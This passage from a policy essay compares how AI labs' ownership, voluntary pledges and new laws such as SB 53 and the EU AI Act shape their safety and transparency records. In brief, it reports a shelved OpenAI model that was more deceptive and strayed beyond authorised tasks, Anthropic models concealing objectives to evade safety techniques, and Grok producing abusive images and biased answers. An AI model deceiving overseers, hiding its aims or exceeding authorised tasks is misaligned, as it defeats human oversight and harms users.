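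A better approach is to follow one lab over time while its owner stays the same. Of the six companies assessed in every edition, Meta had the highest transparency score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes throughout, so his control can't explain the change. Part of the fall reflects tougher marking, since only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, but Google and Anthropic faced the new questions too and lost only about five points each.

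Knowing who owns a lab may help us identify who can change its behaviour, but not do much to help us predict the direction of the change. A dominant owner might make large swings more likely, because he can reverse a policy without persuading anyone. Meta fits that idea, but Mistral's score fell even further.

### Late reports and weaker promises

The indexes measure what was public on a given date and give little weight to whether it was published on time. A safety report is most useful before or at a model's release, while customers can still decide not to use it.

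In 2025, labs under every form of control except Anthropic's published model documentation late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained it had broken a public commitment, and that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, then launched Grok 4 in July and published the model's safety report in August.

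Labs also change their models after release, often without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (2026) graded nine companies on how well they disclose such changes. OpenAI came first with 62% of the available points, although it trails Google and Anthropic in the Transparency Index. Meta came last with about 22%.

Anthropic has delivered its reports on time but has weakened a more important promise in its safety framework, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on their rivals. The experts called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before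 governments have a lasting replacement.

Those four labs are controlled in four different ways, yet all of them weakened their pledges. Competition between them is the obvious explanation. Meta weakened its pledge even though Zuckerberg has enough votes to ignore that competition in theory, as supporters of owner control hope a founder would.

### Grok and its regulators

xAI offers the clearest link between an owner and a product's behaviour. In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing the chatbot's instructions, which is more than some careful labs do.

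In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and withdrew the instructions. The same week, researchers noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. Within a week, however, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

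The worst episode began in late December 2025, when people on X, Musk's social network, started asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Governments and the company then moved quickly:

1. On 9 January 2026, X limited the image tool in public replies to paying subscribers, which critics said only turned the abuse into a paid service.
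2. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend.
3. On 12 January, Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.
4. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.
5. On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own case, and in February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris.

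Musk had dismissed some of the criticism as an excuse for censorship and had enough votes to keep ignoring it, but he gave way within about two weeks. The countries that blocked Grok used their control over a market, in line with the bargaining view, while Ofcom and the Commission relied on laws that already covered X. The threats all came from outside the company and arrived together, so it is hard to say which kind mattered more.

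Labs without a dominant owner have also had serious incidents. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that followed conversations with their chatbots. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming minors. The early Grok cases differ in that the failures so often followed the owner's known opinions.

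### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

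This counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company held back a finished product while it was losing money and competing with labs that release a new model every few weeks. The sacrifice was limited, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Customers also dislike a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so caution and commercial interest partly coincided.

It is less clear that the nonprofit parent deserves the credit. OpenAI's executives normally decide on releases, and no public account shows that the foundation's safety committee had to use its power to halt one. Managers who care about their own standards could have made the same choice under any form of ownership, as supporters of owner control would expect. But the executives could also have decided the other way. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its internal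 safety advisers.

At xAI, the institute's experts found no procedure linking worrying test results to release decisions. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Musk might still stop a dangerous model, but outsiders could not predict whether he would.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use, and did the same with V4 in April 2026. Its rich owner shared them without being forced to. Access to the weights is also more secure than access under Celera's data terms was, because DeepSeek can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

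After years of sharing its Llama models, Meta launched its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026, but kept the weights to itself and said it hoped to open later versions. The change suited its business. While Meta made its money from advertising, giving Llama away cost it few sales and weakened rivals that sold access to their models, much as Merck's free gene index had weakened a competitor's. Once Meta had spent heavily on researchers and data centres to build a model worth selling, it stood to lose more sales by giving that model away.

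DeepSeek has now taken outside money, so it may face the same temptation. Labs without a dominant owner also share models. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Google has published its smaller Gemma models since 2024.

A lab can publish its models' weights and still disclose little about how it works. Stanford HAI points out that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are all quite opaque despite their open models, and Wan and colleagues give the three an average transparency score of 30. For example, a researcher can study R1 in detail without learning what data DeepSeek trained it on.

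Open weights can also make a model less safe, since users can train the safeguards out of it. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave when they act on their own as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The Transparency Index gives a point for open weights, whereas the Safety Index measures whether a company stops people from training away its safeguards, which is very hard once the weights are public. That may be one reason why DeepSeek comes close to OpenAI in the Transparency Index but far behind it in the Safety Index.

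### Lévesque's study

The most detailed comparison of corporate structures is *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) by Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada. The paper, which the AI Now Institute published in November, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all say they want to benefit humanity but have different legal structures.

Lévesque concludes that the structures made little difference, because each company resolved conflicts in favour of its financial interest. In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) says the structures cannot withstand financial pressure and that stock-market listings increase it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, despite revenue of $33.2 billion. But a listing also lets campaigners buy shares and hold the company to what it tells investors.

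The direction of this argument seems right. It fits the weakened pledges to pause and Altman's return in 2023. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks* describes a similar concern from a paper, that directors appointed to protect a mission may do so less effectively because investors can still override them.

But labs don't always put money first. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. OpenAI shelved a model. A sceptic could answer that both companies were protecting their reputations, which are also worth money, but then almost nothing a lab did could count as evidence against the claim that money always comes first.

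Lévesque's study leaves out xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, so it can't show whether labs with one dominant owner do any better. Supporters of owner control could even use it to argue that if financial pressure corrupts a mission, a founder whom investors can't remove should resist that pressure best. The records of Meta and xAI give this argument little support. DeepSeek would have been the best test, since Liang funded it himself, free of outside investors, until June 2026. It got the second-lowest safety score of the nine companies and has not published a safety framework.

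### Laws that apply whoever the owner is

Until recently a lab could decline to publish anything about safety. Three laws have begun to change that:

| Law | In force | Main duties for frontier AI labs | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
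| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union's AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |

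The American penalties are tiny for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The laws rely more on embarrassment and on making it illegal for a lab to break a framework it has published.

They also have gaps. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and, with their affiliates, have over $500 million in yearly revenue. xAI's merger with SpaceX puts it well above the revenue threshold. DeepSeek appears to have used much less computing power to train its published models, so the law may not cover them.

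In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. So the two American labs with a single dominant owner were the least willing to sign, though both must still obey the Act. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, but companies with good records probably found it easier to sign.

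Labs with weak records did respond to legal deadlines. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks or updated existing ones as the American and European deadlines approached. Meta's framework now gets a C− and xAI's a D, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which have published none, get an F. The law doesn't fully explain these changes, since some labs had promised frameworks in 2024. The new documents are often vague about which test results would stop a release and who would decide.

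xAI became less forthcoming in areas the law doesn't cover. In 2026, for the first time, it did not return the institute's questionnaire. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires companies to describe their training data. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their descriptions by the deadline, in varying detail, while xAI challenged the law as a violation of its trade secrets and free speech. A federal court has upheld the main requirements, and the case continues.

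Mistral is based in France and subject to the strictest of the three laws, yet it came last in the Safety Index. But the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could impose fines, so the result shows only that a law does little before anyone enforces it.

Congress may require more than disclosure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Unlike the White House accord, the proposals would bind a lab even if its owner refused to sign.

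The evidence modestly favours the public-law view. A lab's form of ownership predicts its conduct poorly once we account for what it sells and where it is based, whereas legal deadlines led Anthropic, and also the more reluctant xAI and Meta, to publish new documents. The next editions of the two indexes will be a better test, because New York's law and European fines will apply by then. If xAI and Mistral publish detailed frameworks and follow them, the law will have achieved what neither a dominant owner nor a group of investors did. To isolate the effect of ownership, researchers need a lab whose control changes while its staff and products stay much the same, and OpenAI's expected listing in 2027 may come close to that.

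## How far the comparison with AI holds

Supporters of public law say that AI is far more dangerous than a telescope, so a country cannot leave Musk alone the way it could safely leave Lick. Supporters of owner control reply that AI changes too fast for officials who needed decades to reform Hughes's medical institute. On the bargaining view, these differences matter less, because owners still need electricity, permits and customers.

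Some critics distrust historical comparisons with AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026) reviewed a book that draws lessons for AI from the space race, test-tube babies and the early internet. He found these odd choices for an argument about public participation, partly because Musk now dominates American spaceflight. He suggested nuclear weapons or public utilities instead. The same objection applies to comparing AI with privately funded telescopes, because they make private money look harmless.

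*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends the use of historical cases as normal in law, economics and public health. It cites oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented their data, but doesn't claim that AI companies share their motives. That seems the right way to use a case, since it can show how one owner escaped oversight but can't show that the next owner will.

### The size of the harm

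A badly run telescope mostly wastes money, whereas Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. NASA required SpaceX to keep the chance of losing a crew to no more than 1 in 270, or 0.37%. The low end of Amodei's range is 27 times that, and it applies to everyone rather than to one crew. His figure is a startling one from someone who runs an AI lab, though it is a personal guess, whereas NASA's was a standard that engineers had to meet.

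This difference strengthens the lesson of the *Titan* and the gene-splicing bills, that safety rules should cover privately funded work. It also makes the old observatories' freedom a poor precedent for AI.

The danger from AI may also be too large for insurers, whose demands have pushed many shipowners to get their vessels certified. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. American nuclear companies had this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the companies' liability at the combined $560 million. The companies also needed a federal licence, so the government could insist on safety in return for carrying the risk. If AI labs ever ask for similar cover, officials will be well placed to demand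 inspections. Without good inspections, though, a cap on liability would mainly move the losses from the labs to their victims.

A larger danger doesn't guarantee that legislators will act sooner. Chesterman points out that people debating nuclear weapons in 1953 had seen Hiroshima, while AI has produced no comparable disaster.

### When giving things away is unsafe

Publishing the genome did little harm, but publishing a powerful model's weights could help criminals. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, a 2025 paper, notes that nuclear technology needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. A rule like the Bermuda Principles would therefore be reckless for the most capable models.

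A lab could publish much of the information about its models, including most safety test results and incident reports, without releasing the models themselves. Celera's unclear access terms seem to have deterred researchers, so labs should also offer outsiders clear, standard terms.

The genome race is a worse guide to building public rivals to private AI labs. Competition from Celera probably sped up the public genome project, and finishing sooner hurt nobody. In AI, many people fear that speed itself is dangerous. Anthropic has said it won't slow down unless its competitors do, and a government lab trying to build the best model would be one more competitor. A public body that tested models would not add to the race in the same way.

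### A product and its investors

James Lick paid for his telescope as a memorial to himself and is buried beneath it. Unlike Lick, AI labs have customers to lose, so companies such as Celera and OceanGate are better guides to their behaviour than the patrons of the Palomar Observatory.

It is less clear that a lab like Anthropic needs the money too badly to wait. Sharma suggests that boards should model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of spending commitments falling due within a year, so 90 days of them would cost:

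$70.7 billion × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $17.4 billion

Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before its listing. It could have paid those bills seven times with no revenue, and it could keep selling its other models while it delayed one. Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model for a few months out of caution. A longer delay is harder because customers may leave for a rival, and most of its computing contracts run for years.

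Anthropic's own safety policy partly addresses this pressure. Sharma explains that the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. But if their case relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This usefully limits the excuse that somebody else would do it. However, outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the trust's terms, because they need at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares, held for a year and throughout the lawsuit.

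Companies that raise money on capital markets also have a legal duty to disclose, which no telescope patron had. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The length mostly reflects lawyers' caution, since investors find it harder to sue a company that warned them, but some of the warnings are valuable. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

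Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that a prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might cost the company money. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks, many of which have already harmed people who are not shareholders. One entry concerns a fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands. He found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and omits the loss of human skills, and he wants the company to file a second document on risks to the public.

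Anthropic could fairly say that it didn't build the Dutch algorithm. But Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, so asking them to report harms too would be a modest change. Securities law strengthens the case for disclosure rules, but someone other than investors must be able to demand the information.

### Months against decades

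If the performance of leading AI supercomputers keeps doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI measured, it grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 9). That gives a rough idea of how much AI might change while officials act:

| Episode | Time taken | Growth in computing over the same time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge's gene-splicing rules, from pause to ordinance | 7 months | 1.7 times |
| OpenAI's restructuring, from proposal to settlement | 10 months | 2.2 times |
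| Gene splicing, from the scientists' pause to federal guidelines | 23 months | 6 times |
| Bell Labs, from lawsuit to decree | 84 months | 650 times |
| Hughes's institute, from his death to the court's ruling | 93 months | 1,300 times |

The trend may not last, so the bottom rows are illustrations rather than forecasts. They still suggest that a long lawsuit would reach a frontier lab several generations of models too late. Cambridge and the two attorneys general acted much faster because they already had authority and an owner wanted their approval. The Commerce Department was faster still when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

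Speed is therefore a weaker argument for owner control than it first appears. It is mostly a reason to give officials their powers before they need them, and it makes the Hughes reforms a bad model for AI.

But those officials will have to act while they know little. Vermeer describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change a new technology but can't yet see its harm. By the time they see the harm, changing it has become expensive. Fast development shortens the time between these stages, so a good rule for AI needs a revision date.

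### The projects nobody remembers

The historical cases are famous, which is a problem whatever they are compared with. Historians write about the Lick Observatory because it was built, and a private project that runs out of money before it starts leaves them much less to study.

One such project was Sentinel, a $450 million space telescope that would look for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. The B612 Foundation, a California charity led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced it in 2012 and planned to raise the money from donors, as a museum does for a new building.

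The agreement it signed with NASA was a good bargain on paper. NASA would provide technical advice and communicate with the telescope through its network of radio dishes, help worth roughly $30 million according to Scientific American. In return, B612 would give its data to the public clearinghouse for asteroid observations. *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* lists the milestones:

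- November 2012: start the contract with the builder
- October 2013: preliminary design review
- October 2014: critical design review
- December 2016: launch

A NASA official told an advisory group in July 2014 that B612 had met none of the milestones due by then. B612 needed $30 million to $40 million a year, but SpaceNews found that it took in a little over $1.6 million in 2013 and spent nearly all of it. At that rate, B612 would have needed about 280 years to raise $450 million, even if it had spent nothing on anything else. NASA ended the agreement in August 2015, and B612 later gave up on Sentinel. NASA went on to develop its own asteroid telescope.

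A history of completed telescopes overstates how reliably private money delivers them, because it leaves out projects like Sentinel, which B612 never finished. A spokeswoman for the charity said it had announced the telescope only because nobody else was solving the problem. A government that had relied on the promise would have lost years. NASA lost only about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time, because it had tied its help to milestones and could leave when B612 missed them. Officials who trade land or power for access to an AI lab could also tie their help to milestones and keep the right to leave.

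B612 is not a fair test of how projects fare under a committed patron, because it was seeking donations and had no backer like Lick or Keck. Public projects also fail. Scientific American's *The U.S. Just Axed Its Boldest Cosmology Experiment in Generations* describes the end of American support for CMB-S4, a plan to study the afterglow of the Big Bang. Nobody has counted how often each kind of project fails.

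The record can also be biased against private owners because failures become famous. The *Titan* is well known because it imploded, while few people can name a submersible that has dived safely for years. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often owners behave badly.

The cases also offer few comparison groups. Economists compared Celera's genes with one another and Bell's patents with similar patents, so we can be fairly confident about how restrictions affected later research. But there is no company like OceanGate with a stronger board, or institute like Hughes's with more trustees, to use for comparison. The evidence is strongest on data sharing and weakest on safety and control, which matter more for AI.

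Other historical comparisons have the same weakness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe on the "n=1 problem", the difficulty of learning from something that happened only once. Research on private patrons at least covers several cases, though most are American.

### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer's 2024 study for RAND, an American research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering rather than with patrons. He chose these four because influential people had already proposed governing AI in the same ways as these technologies, and because they differ so much from one another. He asked whether each was dangerous, had both military and civilian uses, was expensive to develop and depended on physical things that officials could control.

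Agreement on norms was important in all four. In 1979 the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying agency, began talking openly with academics who studied encryption, and they agreed on a limited review of research. The agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption, and most of the export limits ended within a few years of 1996. Determined users had obtained strong encryption anyway, and the weaker versions designed for export left security holes that people were still finding decades later.

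Vermeer also found that governments control physical things, such as uranium, much more easily than knowledge or software. And he thought that any successful system would need public and private bodies to work together, as they did when the American government paid for the early internet and later handed it to private organisations. He matched these lessons to three possible futures:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on controllable equipment, something like the international nuclear agency may suit it.
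- If AI poses little risk, private bodies could mostly govern it, as they do the internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, governments should work through trusted scientific institutions, as with genetic engineering, and be wary of repeating the encryption controls.

Parts of both the first and third futures have since come about. A leading lab signs computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Governments have not built the nuclear-style agency, and Chesterman notes that the digital agreement United Nations members adopted in 2024 didn't mention one.

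Vermeer's doubts about voluntary pauses look sound, since four labs have weakened their pledges to pause. His finding about physical assets needs a qualification, because officials can treat a model almost like a physical object while a lab keeps the only copies. Export controls failed against encryption because people could copy the software, but they worked on Anthropic within days because its models ran on computers it controlled. Once the lab or a thief publishes the weights, the encryption precedent applies.

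The study has the same selection problem as the history of patrons, because Vermeer chose comparisons that were already popular. None of them shows what happens when one person controls the technology. Vermeer concludes that AI resembles each of the four in some ways but matches none. That is reasonable, but a government would still have to work out which future it faces.

### Scoring the tycoons

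How much power AI's owners have is a separate question, and in April 2026 The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* tried to answer it. For each of 11 waves of technology in America over 150 years, the magazine picked the five people most responsible for controlling and spreading the technology. It scored them on their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, on their personal wealth, and on how firmly they controlled their companies. It adjusted the numbers for the size of the economy or population at the time.

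Henry Ford ranked first, Jeff Bezos fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh. But Musk owed his place mainly to cars and rockets, and Zuckerberg to social media. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, ranked in the bottom half.

This could reassure supporters of owner control, especially as The Economist also argues that tycoons are needed to spread new technology. But the magazine called its figures a best estimate, because the older data were poor and the score for control was subjective. That score probably has a large effect on the top of the list. Ford employed about 0.15% of Americans in 1925, while Amazon's million American workers are about 0.3%. Ford's great advantage over Bezos was that his family owned the entire company.

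The score for control also went out of date quickly. The Economist marked Amodei down for owning only a small stake in Anthropic, but six months later the company disclosed the founders' controlling share. Amodei has to share that power, but the size of his stake is now a poor measure of it.

Counting employees as a source of an owner's power is questionable for AI. Employees can also restrain an owner. A strike forced Ford to recognise a union in 1941, OpenAI's staff overruled their board in 2023, and it was OceanGate's engineers who knew its hull was dangerous. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models already write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. As an owner needs fewer employees, fewer people are able to refuse what the owner asks. The history of the old patrons offers no guide to a laboratory that could run almost without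 scientists, because those patrons always needed astronomers.

The ranking also leaves out harm to outsiders. Rockefeller at his richest could not have endangered the whole world by releasing a faulty product.

### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from the older cases | Does it hold for AI? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety rules should cover private money | Yes, more strongly | The harm can reach people who took no part |
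| Governments should set terms before they depend on an owner | Yes, more strongly | A lab can become hard to replace within months |
| Help for a private project should depend on milestones | Yes | Owners can promise more than they deliver |
| Free data speeds up other people's research | In part | It holds for test results, but publishing dangerous weights is different |
| Governments can buy time on private instruments | In part | Visitors need supervision and a current model |
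| A public rival keeps owners in check | In part | It could help with testing but might speed up a race |
| Courts can reform an organisation after its founder has gone | Mostly no | The ruling would come too late |
| A rich patron can afford to ignore impatient people | Mostly no | Labs have customers, investors and rivals |
| Governments can leave a patron alone until something goes wrong | No | The first serious accident could be too large to repair |

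Overall, the differences favour the public-law view. They weaken the owner-control view most, because many of its best cases involved harmless instruments and patrons who sold nothing. The bargaining view's lessons about access and timing still apply, but a contract protects only what the buyer thinks to ask for.

Researchers could get better evidence by listing every large private science project when its backers announce it, then following them all, including those that disappear. For AI, they could compare labs just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law, before and after they cross it. There are few such labs, so the results would be rough, but they would help separate the effect of the law from the effect of the owner's character.
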